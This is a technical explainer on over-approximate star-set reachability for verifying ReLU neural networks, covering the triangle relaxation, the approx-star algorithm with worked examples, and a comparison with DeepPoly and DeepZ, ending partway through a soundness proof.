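# Over-approximate star reachability for ReLU networks: triangle relaxation with added predicate variables

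## Background: verifying a ReLU network with sets

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because even a small region contains infinitely many inputs and a test covers only finitely many. A verifier handles the whole region at once. One method, over-approximate star reachability, represents the input region as a geometric object called a star set and passes it through the network one layer at a time. The resulting region is certain to contain every output the network can produce from those inputs, so if it contains no bad output, the network is safe for those inputs. The method suits networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

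### The verification problem

A verification question has a network f, a set I of inputs, and a set U of unsafe outputs. The network is safe on I if no input in I leads to an output in U:

f(I) ∩ U = ∅

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) states the problem this way and defines both I and U by finitely many linear inequalities. A bounded region of this kind is a polytope, and a region defined by a single inequality is a half-space.

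Image classification is a typical case, and Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) use it as their example in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. The network correctly labels an image x₀ as a seven, and each pixel may change by at most ε, so the input set is a box around x₀. An output is unsafe if the score for any other digit equals or exceeds the score for seven. Each of the nine other digits therefore gives one unsafe half-space, and the verifier has to show that no output reachable from the box lies in any of them.

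Some tools use the reverse formulation. In the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the specification file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists.

The networks themselves are simple to write down. A feed-forward ReLU network takes an input y₀ and computes, for each layer k,

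xₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ, yₖ = ReLU(xₖ)

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights, bₖ is a vector of offsets, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Each entry of xₖ is the pre-activation of one neuron, meaning the value that enters its ReLU. (Many networks leave out the ReLU on the last layer, which changes nothing important here.) The reachable set of a layer contains all the values the layer can output when the input ranges over I. It follows the same recursion, with sets in place of points: R₀ = I, and Rₖ contains ReLU(Wₖy + bₖ) for every y in Rₖ₋₁. The network is safe exactly when the last of these sets does not meet U.

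Computing the last reachable set exactly would answer the question, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm has a manageable running time in the worst case. Many verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains the reachable set. If the over-approximation does not intersect U, neither does the reachable set. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the intersection may contain only points that the network never outputs.

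A verifier is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always right, and complete if it eventually decides every question. An over-approximating method is sound but not complete, and it returns either "safe" or "unknown". After an "unknown", a tool can still search for a real violation. NNV (Tran, Yang et al., 2020) does this by running the network on sample inputs, and it reports "unsafe" if any of the outputs lands in U.

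Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the network rounds its numbers when it runs. A proof of safety is therefore sound for the idealised network, but cases very close to the boundary of U can come out differently on a real machine.

How far the larger set overshoots matters a great deal. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output

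y = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1)

Neither pre-activation is ever negative, so y = (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1 for every input. A verifier that records only a separate interval for each neuron loses the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. The first neuron lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so the verifier concludes that y lies between −1 and 3. If the unsafe outputs are those with y ≤ 0, it has to answer "unknown", even though y is always 1.

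### Star sets

A star set keeps track of such dependencies. It is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩ that stands for the set of points

x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d

The vector c is the centre and the columns of the matrix V are the basis vectors. The entries of α are the predicate variables, and the predicate P is the set of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d that α must satisfy. If x has n entries and α has m, then V is n × m. Every entry of x is computed from the same α, so the star can represent dependencies between neurons.

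In the example just given, one predicate variable α between −1 and 1 represents the input. The two hidden neurons form a star with centre (2, 1) and the single basis vector (1, 1). Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives centre 1 and basis vector 0, so the resulting star contains only the point 1, which is correct.

An example with two predicate variables shows more. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and require also that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. This region is a square with its upper right corner cut off. As a star it has centre (0, 0), the 2 × 2 identity matrix for V, and a predicate of five inequalities:

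α₁ ≤ 1, −α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ ≤ 1, −α₂ ≤ 1, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1

The same method turns any bounded polytope into a star, with the origin as the centre, the identity matrix as V, and the polytope's inequalities as P. At this point α equals x, but the two differ once the set passes through a layer.

### Three operations on a star

**Affine maps.** The first half of a layer multiplies by W and adds b. Applied to a star, this gives

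⟨Wc + b, WV, P⟩

The centre and the basis vectors change, and the predicate does not. Suppose the first layer of the example network has two neurons with pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1

The result is exact, with new centre (−1, 1), a new V whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the same five inequalities.

The main reason to use stars instead of plain polytopes is that affine maps are easier to compute on them. A program that stores a polytope as a list of inequalities on x generally has to convert the list into corner points and back to apply an affine map, which is slow in high dimensions. A box over 5 inputs has 32 corners, but the number grows to 2⁷⁸⁴ for 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image. For a star, the same step takes two matrix multiplications and an addition.

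**Intersection with a half-space.** To keep only the points of a star with h·x ≤ g, substitute c + Vα for x and move the constant to the right:

(hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc

This is one more inequality on α, so the intersection adds one row to P and leaves c and V unchanged. In the example, keeping the part where z₂ ≥ 0 requires 1 + α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0, so the new row is α₂ − α₁ ≤ 1.

The safety check at the end of the network uses the same operation. The verifier intersects the final star with U and checks whether any α satisfies all the inequalities. If none does, the star does not intersect U.

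**The range of one coordinate.** Write Vᵢ for row i of V. The lowest and highest values of coordinate i are

lᵢ = cᵢ + min Vᵢα and uᵢ = cᵢ + max Vᵢα, subject to Cα ≤ d

Each of these is a linear program (LP), the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Standard solvers handle LPs reliably and in polynomial time, but each LP still requires solving a small optimisation problem rather than just computing a sum. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) lists this bounding operation, the affine map and the half-space intersection among the properties that make stars useful for verification.

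We can easily check the ranges of z₁ and z₂ in the example by hand, because a linear function over a polytope takes its extreme values at corners. The corners of the predicate are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Evaluating z₁ and z₂ at all five gives a range of −3 to 0 for z₁ and −1 to 3 for z₂.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a star whose predicate variables are limited only by separate intervals, with no inequality that ties two of them together. By shifting the centre and rescaling the basis vectors, one can always make every interval run from −1 to 1. The range of a coordinate then needs no LP. To make cᵢ + Vᵢα as large as possible, set each αⱼ to 1 where the entry Vᵢⱼ is positive and to −1 where it is negative. For the smallest value, do the reverse. The range is therefore

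cᵢ − Σⱼ|Vᵢⱼ| to cᵢ + Σⱼ|Vᵢⱼ|

which costs one pass along a row of the matrix.

Zonotopes are faster but less accurate. They are always symmetric about their centre, so they cannot represent a triangle or a square with one corner missing, and cutting one with a half-space usually produces a set that is not a zonotope. In the running example, using a zonotope means dropping the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 and keeping the full square. The closed formula then gives the same range as the LPs for z₂, but for z₁ it gives −3 to 1 instead of −3 to 0. With an upper bound of 1, a verifier can no longer conclude that the ReLU always outputs 0, so it has to treat the neuron differently.

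### Stable and unstable neurons

What a ReLU does to a set depends on the range of its pre-activation, from l to u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the star passes through as it is. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and the verifier sets that neuron's entry of c and its row of V to zero. Both cases are exact, and such neurons are stable. The difficulty comes only from unstable neurons, those with l below 0 and u above 0. (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, call them crossing neurons.)

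A neuron may be stable over a small box of inputs and unstable over a larger one. Whether a verifier can establish that a neuron is stable also depends on how tight its bounds are. In the example, the LPs show that z₁ never exceeds 0, so the first neuron is stable and its output is zero. The zonotope's upper bound of 1 is too loose to establish this, so a verifier that relies on it has to handle the bend in the ReLU, even though z₁ never crosses it. The second neuron is unstable because z₂ ranges from −1 to 3.

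### Why exact analysis splits the set

Applying ReLU to an unstable neuron can bend the set. Suppose one input x between −1 and 1 feeds two neurons with pre-activations x and x + 2. Before the ReLU, the possible pairs of values form a straight segment from (−1, 1) to (1, 3). Afterwards, they form a path from (0, 1) up to (0, 2) and then diagonally to (1, 3). A star with linear inequalities is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so no single star can represent this bent path exactly.

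The exact star method avoids this by splitting the star in two at each unstable neuron. In the first piece, the pre-activation is at least zero and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. In the second, it is at most zero and the neuron's output is set to zero. Each piece gains one predicate row and no new variables. In the running example, splitting on the second neuron gives one star with the extra row α₂ − α₁ ≤ 1 and outputs (0, 1 + α₁ − α₂), and another with the extra row α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1 and the single output (0, 0).

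Because α still stands for the original input, the exact method can also trace a violation back to an input that causes it. If these two neurons are the network's outputs and a second output of 2.5 or more is unsafe, the first star contains unsafe points. For example, α = (1, −1) gives a second output of 3, so the input (1, −1) is a real counterexample. If only second outputs of 4 or more are unsafe, a violation would require α₁ − α₂ ≥ 3, which the box rules out, so the network is safe.

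The drawback is the number of stars, which every unstable neuron can double because each star that reaches it may be split in two. A network with N neurons may therefore end with as many as 2ᴺ stars, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Real counts are usually far lower, partly because many neurons are stable and partly because many combinations of signs cannot occur. With a single input and one layer of N neurons, for instance, the cuts divide the input interval into at most N + 1 pieces. But a low count is not guaranteed, and the possible exponential growth motivates a method that never splits stars.

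The approximate star method, or approx-star, keeps a single star per layer. At each unstable neuron, it adds one predicate variable and confines it to a triangle around the ReLU's graph. The resulting star contains some outputs that the network cannot produce, so the method is not complete, though it is still sound. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019) first described the method, alongside the exact version, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* and implemented both in NNV, a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University. According to *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the current release still offers both. Stony Brook University's nnenum also uses star sets, and its paper, *nnenum* (2021), describes combining fast over-approximations with splitting for the cases that the over-approximations cannot settle.

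## One unstable neuron: the triangle and the new predicate variable

The approximate star method confines the output of each unstable neuron to a triangle, and the triangle's three sides become three new rows of the star's predicate.

### The triangle

Suppose a neuron has pre-activation x between l and u, where l < 0 < u, and output y. Over this interval, the graph of ReLU is two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (u, u).

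The triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) is the convex hull of this graph, meaning the smallest convex region that contains it. The triangle contains the graph because the graph's two segments are two of its sides. All three corners lie on the graph, so any convex region that contains the graph also contains the corners and therefore the whole triangle.

Each side of the triangle gives one inequality. The flat side gives y ≥ 0, and the side from (0, 0) to (u, u) gives y ≥ x. The third side joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so it climbs by u over a horizontal distance of u − l. Its slope is u/(u − l), and the triangle lies below it:

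y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These three inequalities also imply l ≤ x ≤ u, so we don't need to add those bounds as separate constraints. Since y is at least 0, the right-hand side of the third inequality cannot be negative, so x ≥ l. Since y is also at least x, we get x ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), which simplifies to x ≤ u.

For a given x, the triangle allows every y from ReLU(x) up to the sloping upper side. The gap between the two is zero at both ends of the interval and largest at x = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the largest gap is 0.5. If the verifier computes looser intermediate bounds of −2 and 2 for the same neuron, it grows to 1. If the interval barely crosses zero, the relaxation adds little error. With l = −0.01 and u = 1, for example, the largest gap is about 0.01.

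A zonotope cannot represent a triangle, and Tran and colleagues note that the zonotope method uses a parallelogram instead. The parallelogram's lower side passes through (0, 0), parallel to the triangle's upper side. The parallelogram has area −lu, twice that of the triangle.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the three inequalities for a different kind of verifier, which builds one LP with a variable for every neuron and uses it to rule out combinations of active and inactive neurons during a search. The verifier first computes l and u with interval arithmetic, which pushes a separate interval through the network for each neuron. It then minimises and maximises each variable with the LP and rebuilds the triangles from the tighter bounds, several times if necessary. The star method uses the same triangles but builds its set one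 layer at a time.

Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, describe the result as the least conservative over-approximation that convex, linear constraints allow. This is true of a single neuron, but not of several neurons together. Suppose one input x between −1 and 1 feeds two neurons with pre-activations x and −x. The outputs always satisfy

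ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

At x = 0, the two triangles allow the first output to be 0.5 and the second to be 0, which gives a difference of 0.5 instead of 0. Adding the linear equation y₁ − y₂ = x would remove this error. Some verifiers relax several neurons jointly to find such constraints, but Antal and colleagues point out in the 2025 journal version that these methods often need exponentially many constraints.

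The journal version also covers inputs with no finite bound, where the triangle becomes an unbounded region. If x has a lower bound l but no upper bound, the third inequality becomes y ≤ x − l. If x has an upper bound u but no lower bound, it becomes y ≤ u. If x has neither bound, only y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x remain. The rest of this explanation assumes a bounded input set.

### The approximate ReLU step

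A layer begins with its affine map, which is exact on a star. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues then applies the same step to each of the layer's neurons in turn. The step takes a star ⟨c, V, P⟩ with m predicate variables and returns a single star.

The example from the background section shows what each line does. Its input region is a square with one corner cut off, and its two pre-activations are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1. After the affine map, the star has centre (−1, 1), a matrix V with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and five inequalities.

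The step for neuron i first solves two LPs to find the range of its pre-activation, from lᵢ to uᵢ. In the example, the ranges are −3 to 0 for z₁ and −1 to 3 for z₂. A layer with n neurons needs 2n of these LPs, which *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* identifies as the main bottleneck of the star approach.

The algorithm treats stable neurons as described earlier. If uᵢ ≤ 0, it zeroes entry i of c and row i of V by multiplying both by M, the identity matrix with column i replaced by zeros. The first neuron of the example is in this case, so the centre becomes (0, 1) and the first row of V becomes (0, 0).

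Only an unstable neuron needs a new variable, αₘ₊₁. The algorithm zeroes entry i of c and row i of V as before, but also appends the unit vector eᵢ to V as a new column, with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Coordinate i of the star now equals αₘ₊₁, because its centre and old coefficients are 0 and its coefficient on the new variable is 1. The second neuron of the example is unstable, so the centre becomes (0, 0) and the rows of V become (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

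At this point αₘ₊₁ could take any value. The algorithm limits it by adding the three sides of the triangle to the predicate. Each old row of C first gets a zero in the new column, since the old inequalities do not involve αₘ₊₁. To write the new rows, let α′ = (α₁, …, αₘ₊₁), and let cᵢ and Vᵢ be the values before zeroing. The pre-activation is then xᵢ = cᵢ + Vᵢα.

The first side, αₘ₊₁ ≥ 0, becomes

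[0, …, 0, −1] α′ ≤ 0

The second side, αₘ₊₁ ≥ cᵢ + Vᵢα, becomes

[Vᵢ, −1] α′ ≤ −cᵢ

The third side takes a little more work. Substituting for xᵢ and leaving out the subscripts on l and u gives

αₘ₊₁ ≤ u(cᵢ + Vᵢα − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side splits into a part that depends on α, which is u/(u − l) · Vᵢα, and a constant. Moving the first part to the left leaves

[−u/(u − l) · Vᵢ, 1] α′ ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l)

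For the second neuron of the example, cᵢ = 1, Vᵢ = (1, −1), l = −1 and u = 3. The three new rows are

−α₃ ≤ 0

α₁ − α₂ − α₃ ≤ −1

−0.75α₁ + 0.75α₂ + α₃ ≤ 1.5

After this step, the star has three variables and eight inequalities, up from two and five. Every unstable neuron adds one variable and three inequalities, so both counts grow as the star moves through the network.

We can check the new rows at the input (1, −1), where z₂ = 3. The second row requires α₃ ≥ 3 and the third requires α₃ ≤ 3, so the output must be 3. This is correct because the triangle has no gap at the upper end of the range.

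### One pixel of an image

Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) work through an example with a single pixel in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*. An ImageStar is a star whose centre and basis vectors are images instead of plain lists of numbers. The pixel has the value x = −1 + α, where α lies between −2 and 2, so x ranges from −3 to 1. This range includes 0, where the ReLU bends.

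The new variable, here β, has to satisfy β ≥ 0 and β ≥ −1 + α. For the third side, u = 1 and u − l = 4, which gives

β ≤ 1 · (−1 + α + 3)/4 = 0.5 + 0.25α

The table compares the true output with the values that the triangle allows.

| α | Pre-activation x | True output | Allowed values of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.875 |
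| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An exact analysis would split the set at α = 1 and keep two ImageStars, whereas the approximate method keeps one, with an error of up to 0.75.

The algorithm in the original 2019 paper by Tran and colleagues misprints the right-hand side of the third row as ul/(u − l) · (1 − cᵢ) instead of u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l). For the pixel, the correct expression gives 0.5 and the printed one gives −1.5. With the misprint, the row requires β ≤ 0.25α − 1.5, which is at most −1 and contradicts β ≥ 0. The star would therefore be empty and could not intersect the unsafe set, so a program that copied the misprint would report the network as safe regardless of the network's behavior.

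The inequality that the same algorithm gives beside this row is correct, so the error is only in the rearrangement. Masara (2023), in *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Differing Layers*, confirms the corrected version. Masara's algorithm handles the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ instead of setting them to zero. Its right-hand side is

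((u − γl)cᵢ + lu(γ − 1))/(u − l)

Setting γ = 0 turns the leaky ReLU into the ordinary one and the expression into u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l). (The 2019 algorithm has a smaller slip one line later. The column of zeros that it adds to C needs one entry for each existing inequality, whereas the printed column has one for each variable.)

### Why the step is sound

Soundness requires that the new star contain every point the ReLU can produce from the old one. Take any point x in the old star. Some α satisfies the old predicate and gives x = c + Vα. Now choose the new variable to be the true output:

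αₘ₊₁ = ReLU(xᵢ)

The old inequalities still hold because α has not changed. The three new ones hold because xᵢ lies between l and u, and the triangle contains the graph of ReLU on that interval. The longer vector α′ therefore satisfies the new predicate. The point it represents in the new star has αₘ₊₁ in position i and agrees with x everywhere else, so it is x with the ReLU applied to neuron i.

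This covers an unstable neuron, and the two stable cases are exact. Repeating the argument for each neuron in each layer shows that the final star contains every output the network can produce from the input set.

The proof holds for any valid bounds l and u, not only the tightest ones. If l is too low or u is too high, the triangle is larger but still contains the graph. A method can therefore remain sound while replacing some of the LPs with faster, looser estimates.

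The new star usually contains points that are not the ReLU output of any point in the old one. If the final star intersects the unsafe set, any α′ in the intersection includes values for the original input variables, and a tool can run the network on that input to check whether the output is unsafe. But α′ may rely on an intermediate value that the ReLU would not produce, so the actual output may be safe.

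### Why the order of the neurons does not matter

Two of the three new rows involve the old variables, but they don't rule out any old values of α. If α satisfies the old predicate, its pre-activation xᵢ lies between l and u, and for every such xᵢ the triangle contains the point (xᵢ, ReLU(xᵢ)). So every old α has at least one matching value of αₘ₊₁. Conversely, every α′ that satisfies the new predicate also satisfies all the old rows. Dropping the last coordinate from the new predicate therefore gives back exactly the old one.

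For any other neuron j in the same layer, the step for neuron i leaves cⱼ unchanged and only adds a zero to the end of Vⱼ. The pre-activation of neuron j still depends only on the old variables, which can take the same values as before. The step therefore does not change the optimal values of neuron j's two LPs.

The bounds lⱼ and uⱼ, and the rows the algorithm builds from them, therefore do not depend on the order in which it processes the neurons. Any order produces the same star, except that the new variables may be numbered differently.

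A program can therefore compute the ranges of all the neurons in a layer immediately after the affine map, running the 2n LPs in parallel. This also keeps the LPs smaller. If the program instead handles a layer's 50 unstable neurons one after another, the LPs for the last neuron include 49 new variables and 147 new rows, none of which can affect the answer.

Unlike the approximate method, the exact star method removes values of the old variables when it splits. Suppose an input x between −1 and 1 feeds two neurons with pre-activations x and x − 0.5. When the exact method splits on the first neuron, the second pre-activation is at most −0.5 in the piece where x ≤ 0, so the second neuron is stable there. The approximate method doesn't split, so it keeps the whole interval, finds a range of −1.5 to 0.5 for the second neuron, and has to add another triangle.

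The method must still process the layers in order, because the next layer's affine map combines the new variables into pre-activations whose ranges depend on the triangles already in the predicate. Later triangles have no effect on earlier layers, by the same argument as before, so solving a layer's LPs again after adding later layers would give the same bounds. Ehlers's repeated tightening can improve its bounds because it starts from interval arithmetic, which is looser. It also includes the property under test in the LP, which can exclude inputs irrelevant to a violation.

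All of this assumes that l and u are valid for every point in the star, as they are when they come from LPs over it. A tool could instead use bounds from another analysis that hold for every value the real network produces, but not for all the extra points in the star. The result would still be sound, because the true outputs would satisfy every row. The new rows could also remove some of the extra points, so LPs solved afterwards could return tighter ranges for the remaining neurons.

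### Two neurons that share their inputs

A layer with two unstable neurons shows what a complete star looks like. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the two pre-activations be

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

The input star has α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂. After the affine map, its centre is (0, 0), the rows of V are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the predicate is the four inequalities of the square. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable.

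With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper side of each triangle has slope 2/4 = 0.5 and passes through y = 1 at x = 0. The first neuron's output becomes α₃, with

α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ α₁ + α₂, α₃ ≤ 0.5(α₁ + α₂) + 1

The second neuron's output becomes α₄, with

α₄ ≥ 0, α₄ ≥ α₁ − α₂, α₄ ≤ 0.5(α₁ − α₂) + 1

The layer's output star has centre (0, 0) and a 2 × 4 matrix V with rows (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The table lists all ten inequalities in its predicate, with the coefficients of C on the left and the entries of d on the right.

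| Source of the row | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | α₄ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input square | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input square | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First neuron, y ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| First neuron, y ≥ x | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| First neuron, upper side | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second neuron, y ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
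| Second neuron, y ≥ x | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second neuron, upper side | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns of V are now zero, so the outputs no longer depend directly on the inputs. The four predicate rows that combine an input variable with an output variable now encode the connection between the two neurons, which V encoded before the ReLU. A verifier that kept only a separate interval for each predicate variable would lose this connection and get the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] as its output set. Finding the star's bounds in later layers therefore requires LPs.

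The star is exact at some inputs and loose at others. At the input (1, 1), the first pre-activation is 2, the upper end of its range, so α₃ must equal 2. The second pre-activation is 0, where the ReLU bends, so α₄ can be anything from 0 to 1. The network's real output there is (2, 0), but the star also contains (2, 1).

No other input produces (2, 1) either. The first output reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and the second output is then 0. Suppose an output is unsafe when its first coordinate is at least 2 and its second is at least 0.5. The network is safe, but the star contains (2, 1), so the approximate method returns "unknown". Running the network on the candidate counterexample (1, 1) gives (2, 0), which is safe. The exact method would prove safety here. If the network had another layer, the approximate star would carry the extra points into it.

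## A small network where the star is tighter than DeepPoly

DeepPoly and DeepZ verify the same kind of network as the approximate star, but without solving LPs. The star's extra computation is worthwhile only where it gives tighter bounds than they do. It does so on a network with one input and two hidden neurons, which is small enough to check by hand.

### DeepPoly

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly, which stores one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each neuron. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation x between l and u, the output y satisfies

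λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the upper side of the triangle. Any λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, because λx is at most 0 when x is negative and at most x when x is positive. DeepPoly uses either λ = 0, which keeps the triangle's side y ≥ 0 and drops y ≥ x, or λ = 1, which does the reverse.

DeepPoly uses λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 for λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for λ = 1, so λ is 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. For an interval from −1 to 3, the areas are 6 and 2, so λ is 1.

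DeepPoly bounds the range of a neuron in a later layer by back-substitution. It writes the neuron's pre-activation in terms of the previous layer's outputs and replaces each output with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line if the output's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. For a lower bound, it swaps the two. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain, then sets each input to the end of its interval that gives the largest value for an upper bound or the smallest for a lower bound.

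Singh and colleagues illustrate this with the two-neuron layer from the end of the previous section, where both pre-activations range from −2 to 2. The two areas are equal, in which case DeepPoly takes λ = 0. The outputs, here called r₁ and r₂, satisfy

0 ≤ r₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0 ≤ r₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1

Suppose a neuron in the next layer has pre-activation r₁ + r₂. Substituting the two upper lines gives an upper bound of x₁ + 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum is at most 3. Adding the separate maximums of r₁ and r₂ would give a bound of 4.

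To prove that one output always exceeds another, DeepPoly substitutes into their difference in the same way. In the full example network of the DeepPoly paper, the separate ranges of the two outputs show only that the difference lies between −1 and 5.5. Substituting into the difference gives a range of 1 to 4, which proves the property.

DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines because keeping both would make the number of possible back-substitutions grow exponentially. If an expression contains p outputs with positive coefficients and each has two lower lines, there are 2ᵖ ways to substitute, or about a million for 20 outputs. The star can keep both lines because it never substitutes. It stores them as rows of the predicate, and the LP solver finds the combination that gives the tightest bound.

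### DeepZ

DeepZ is a year older. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced it in 2018 as a way to pass a zonotope through a network. Like the star, it adds one new variable for each unstable neuron, but the only limit on this variable, ε, is an interval from −1 to 1. The neuron's output becomes

y = λx + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

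As ε runs from −1 to 1, y runs from λx to λx + 2μ, the triangle's upper side. The allowed pairs (x, y) form the parallelogram described earlier. Other slopes also give valid parallelograms, but slope λ gives the smallest area, −lu. The set remains a zonotope, so we can compute its ranges without solving LPs.

### One input and two hidden neurons

Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), f = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.5

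The second neuron's pre-activation, x + 1, is never negative, so the neuron is stable and h₂ = x + 1. The output simplifies to f = h₁ − 0.5x, which equals |x|/2, so its true range is 0 to 0.5. Only the first neuron is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1.

Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for h₁ and 0 to 2 for h₂. Combining the worst-case endpoints of these ranges gives −0.5 to 1.5 for f.

**The star.** Let α₁ be the input and α₂ the new variable for h₁. The triangle adds the rows

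α₂ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ α₁, α₂ ≤ 0.5α₁ + 0.5

and the output is f = α₂ − 0.5α₁. The third row shows that f is at most 0.5. For the lower bound, the first row gives f ≥ −0.5α₁, which is at least 0 when α₁ is negative or zero. The second gives f ≥ 0.5α₁, which is at least 0 when α₁ is positive. The star's range is therefore 0 to 0.5, which is exact.

The areas are equal again, so DeepPoly sets λ = 0 and uses the lower line h₁ ≥ 0. Back-substitution gives f ≥ −0.5x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1. The dropped line h₁ ≥ x would have ruled out that value, since h₁ must be 1 when x = 1. Using λ = 1 instead gives f ≥ 0.5x, which is also −0.5 at x = −1, so running DeepPoly with both values of λ and keeping the better bound would not help. The upper line gives f ≤ 0.5, so DeepPoly's range for f is −0.5 to 0.5.

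In **DeepZ**, λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so h₁ = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε. Subtracting 0.5x leaves f = 0.25 + 0.25ε, which ranges from 0 to 0.5, so DeepZ's bounds on f are also exact.

If outputs of −0.25 or less are unsafe, the star and DeepZ prove the network safe, while DeepPoly returns "unknown".

DeepZ no longer has an advantage over DeepPoly when we only need to bound h₁. DeepZ's formula for h₁, 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε, falls to −0.5 when x and ε are both −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. DeepPoly's constraint h₁ ≥ 0 gives the correct lower bound, and so does the star's first row.

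| Method | Range of f | Range of h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Approximate star | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| DeepPoly | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| DeepZ | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 |

DeepPoly and DeepZ are therefore incomparable, meaning neither is always at least as tight as the other. The star is exact on both questions because it keeps both lower sides of the triangle.

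DeepPoly's bound can be loose even without the equal areas of this example, because a smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound on a particular expression. Suppose x lies between −1 and 3 instead, and the output is h₁ − 0.75h₂ + 0.75, which simplifies to h₁ − 0.75x. DeepPoly now selects λ = 1 without a tie, and its region has an area of 2, compared with 3 for DeepZ's parallelogram. Yet DeepPoly's lower bound is 0.25x, or −0.25 at x = −1, while DeepZ still finds the true minimum of 0.

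The area rule can make a bound worse when the input set shrinks. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* shows that tighter values of l and u reduce the area of DeepPoly's region. The new region may still include points that the old one excluded. In the first example, shrinking the input interval from [−1, 1] to [−0.9, 1] reduces the area from 1 to 0.855, but it also switches λ from 0 to 1. DeepPoly's lower bound on h₁ then drops from 0 to −0.9, while the star's stays at 0. DeepPoly cannot record 0 instead because, according to the DeepPoly paper, the stored interval must contain everything the two lines allow, and the line h₁ ≥ x allows negative values.

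### Why the star is never looser

If the star's intermediate bounds come from LPs, its bounds are never looser than DeepPoly's. The proof is by induction over the layers.

List the values of all the inputs and of every ReLU output up to layer k. Let Sₖ contain every such list that the star's predicate allows, and let Dₖ contain every list that satisfies DeepPoly's upper and lower lines. The claim is that Sₖ is always a subset of Dₖ. At layer 0, both sets are the input box. (If the input set is some other polytope, DeepPoly starts from a box around it, so the claim still holds.)

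Suppose the claim holds for layer k − 1, and take any neuron in layer k. Let l and u be the star's bounds on the neuron's pre-activation, and let L and U be DeepPoly's.

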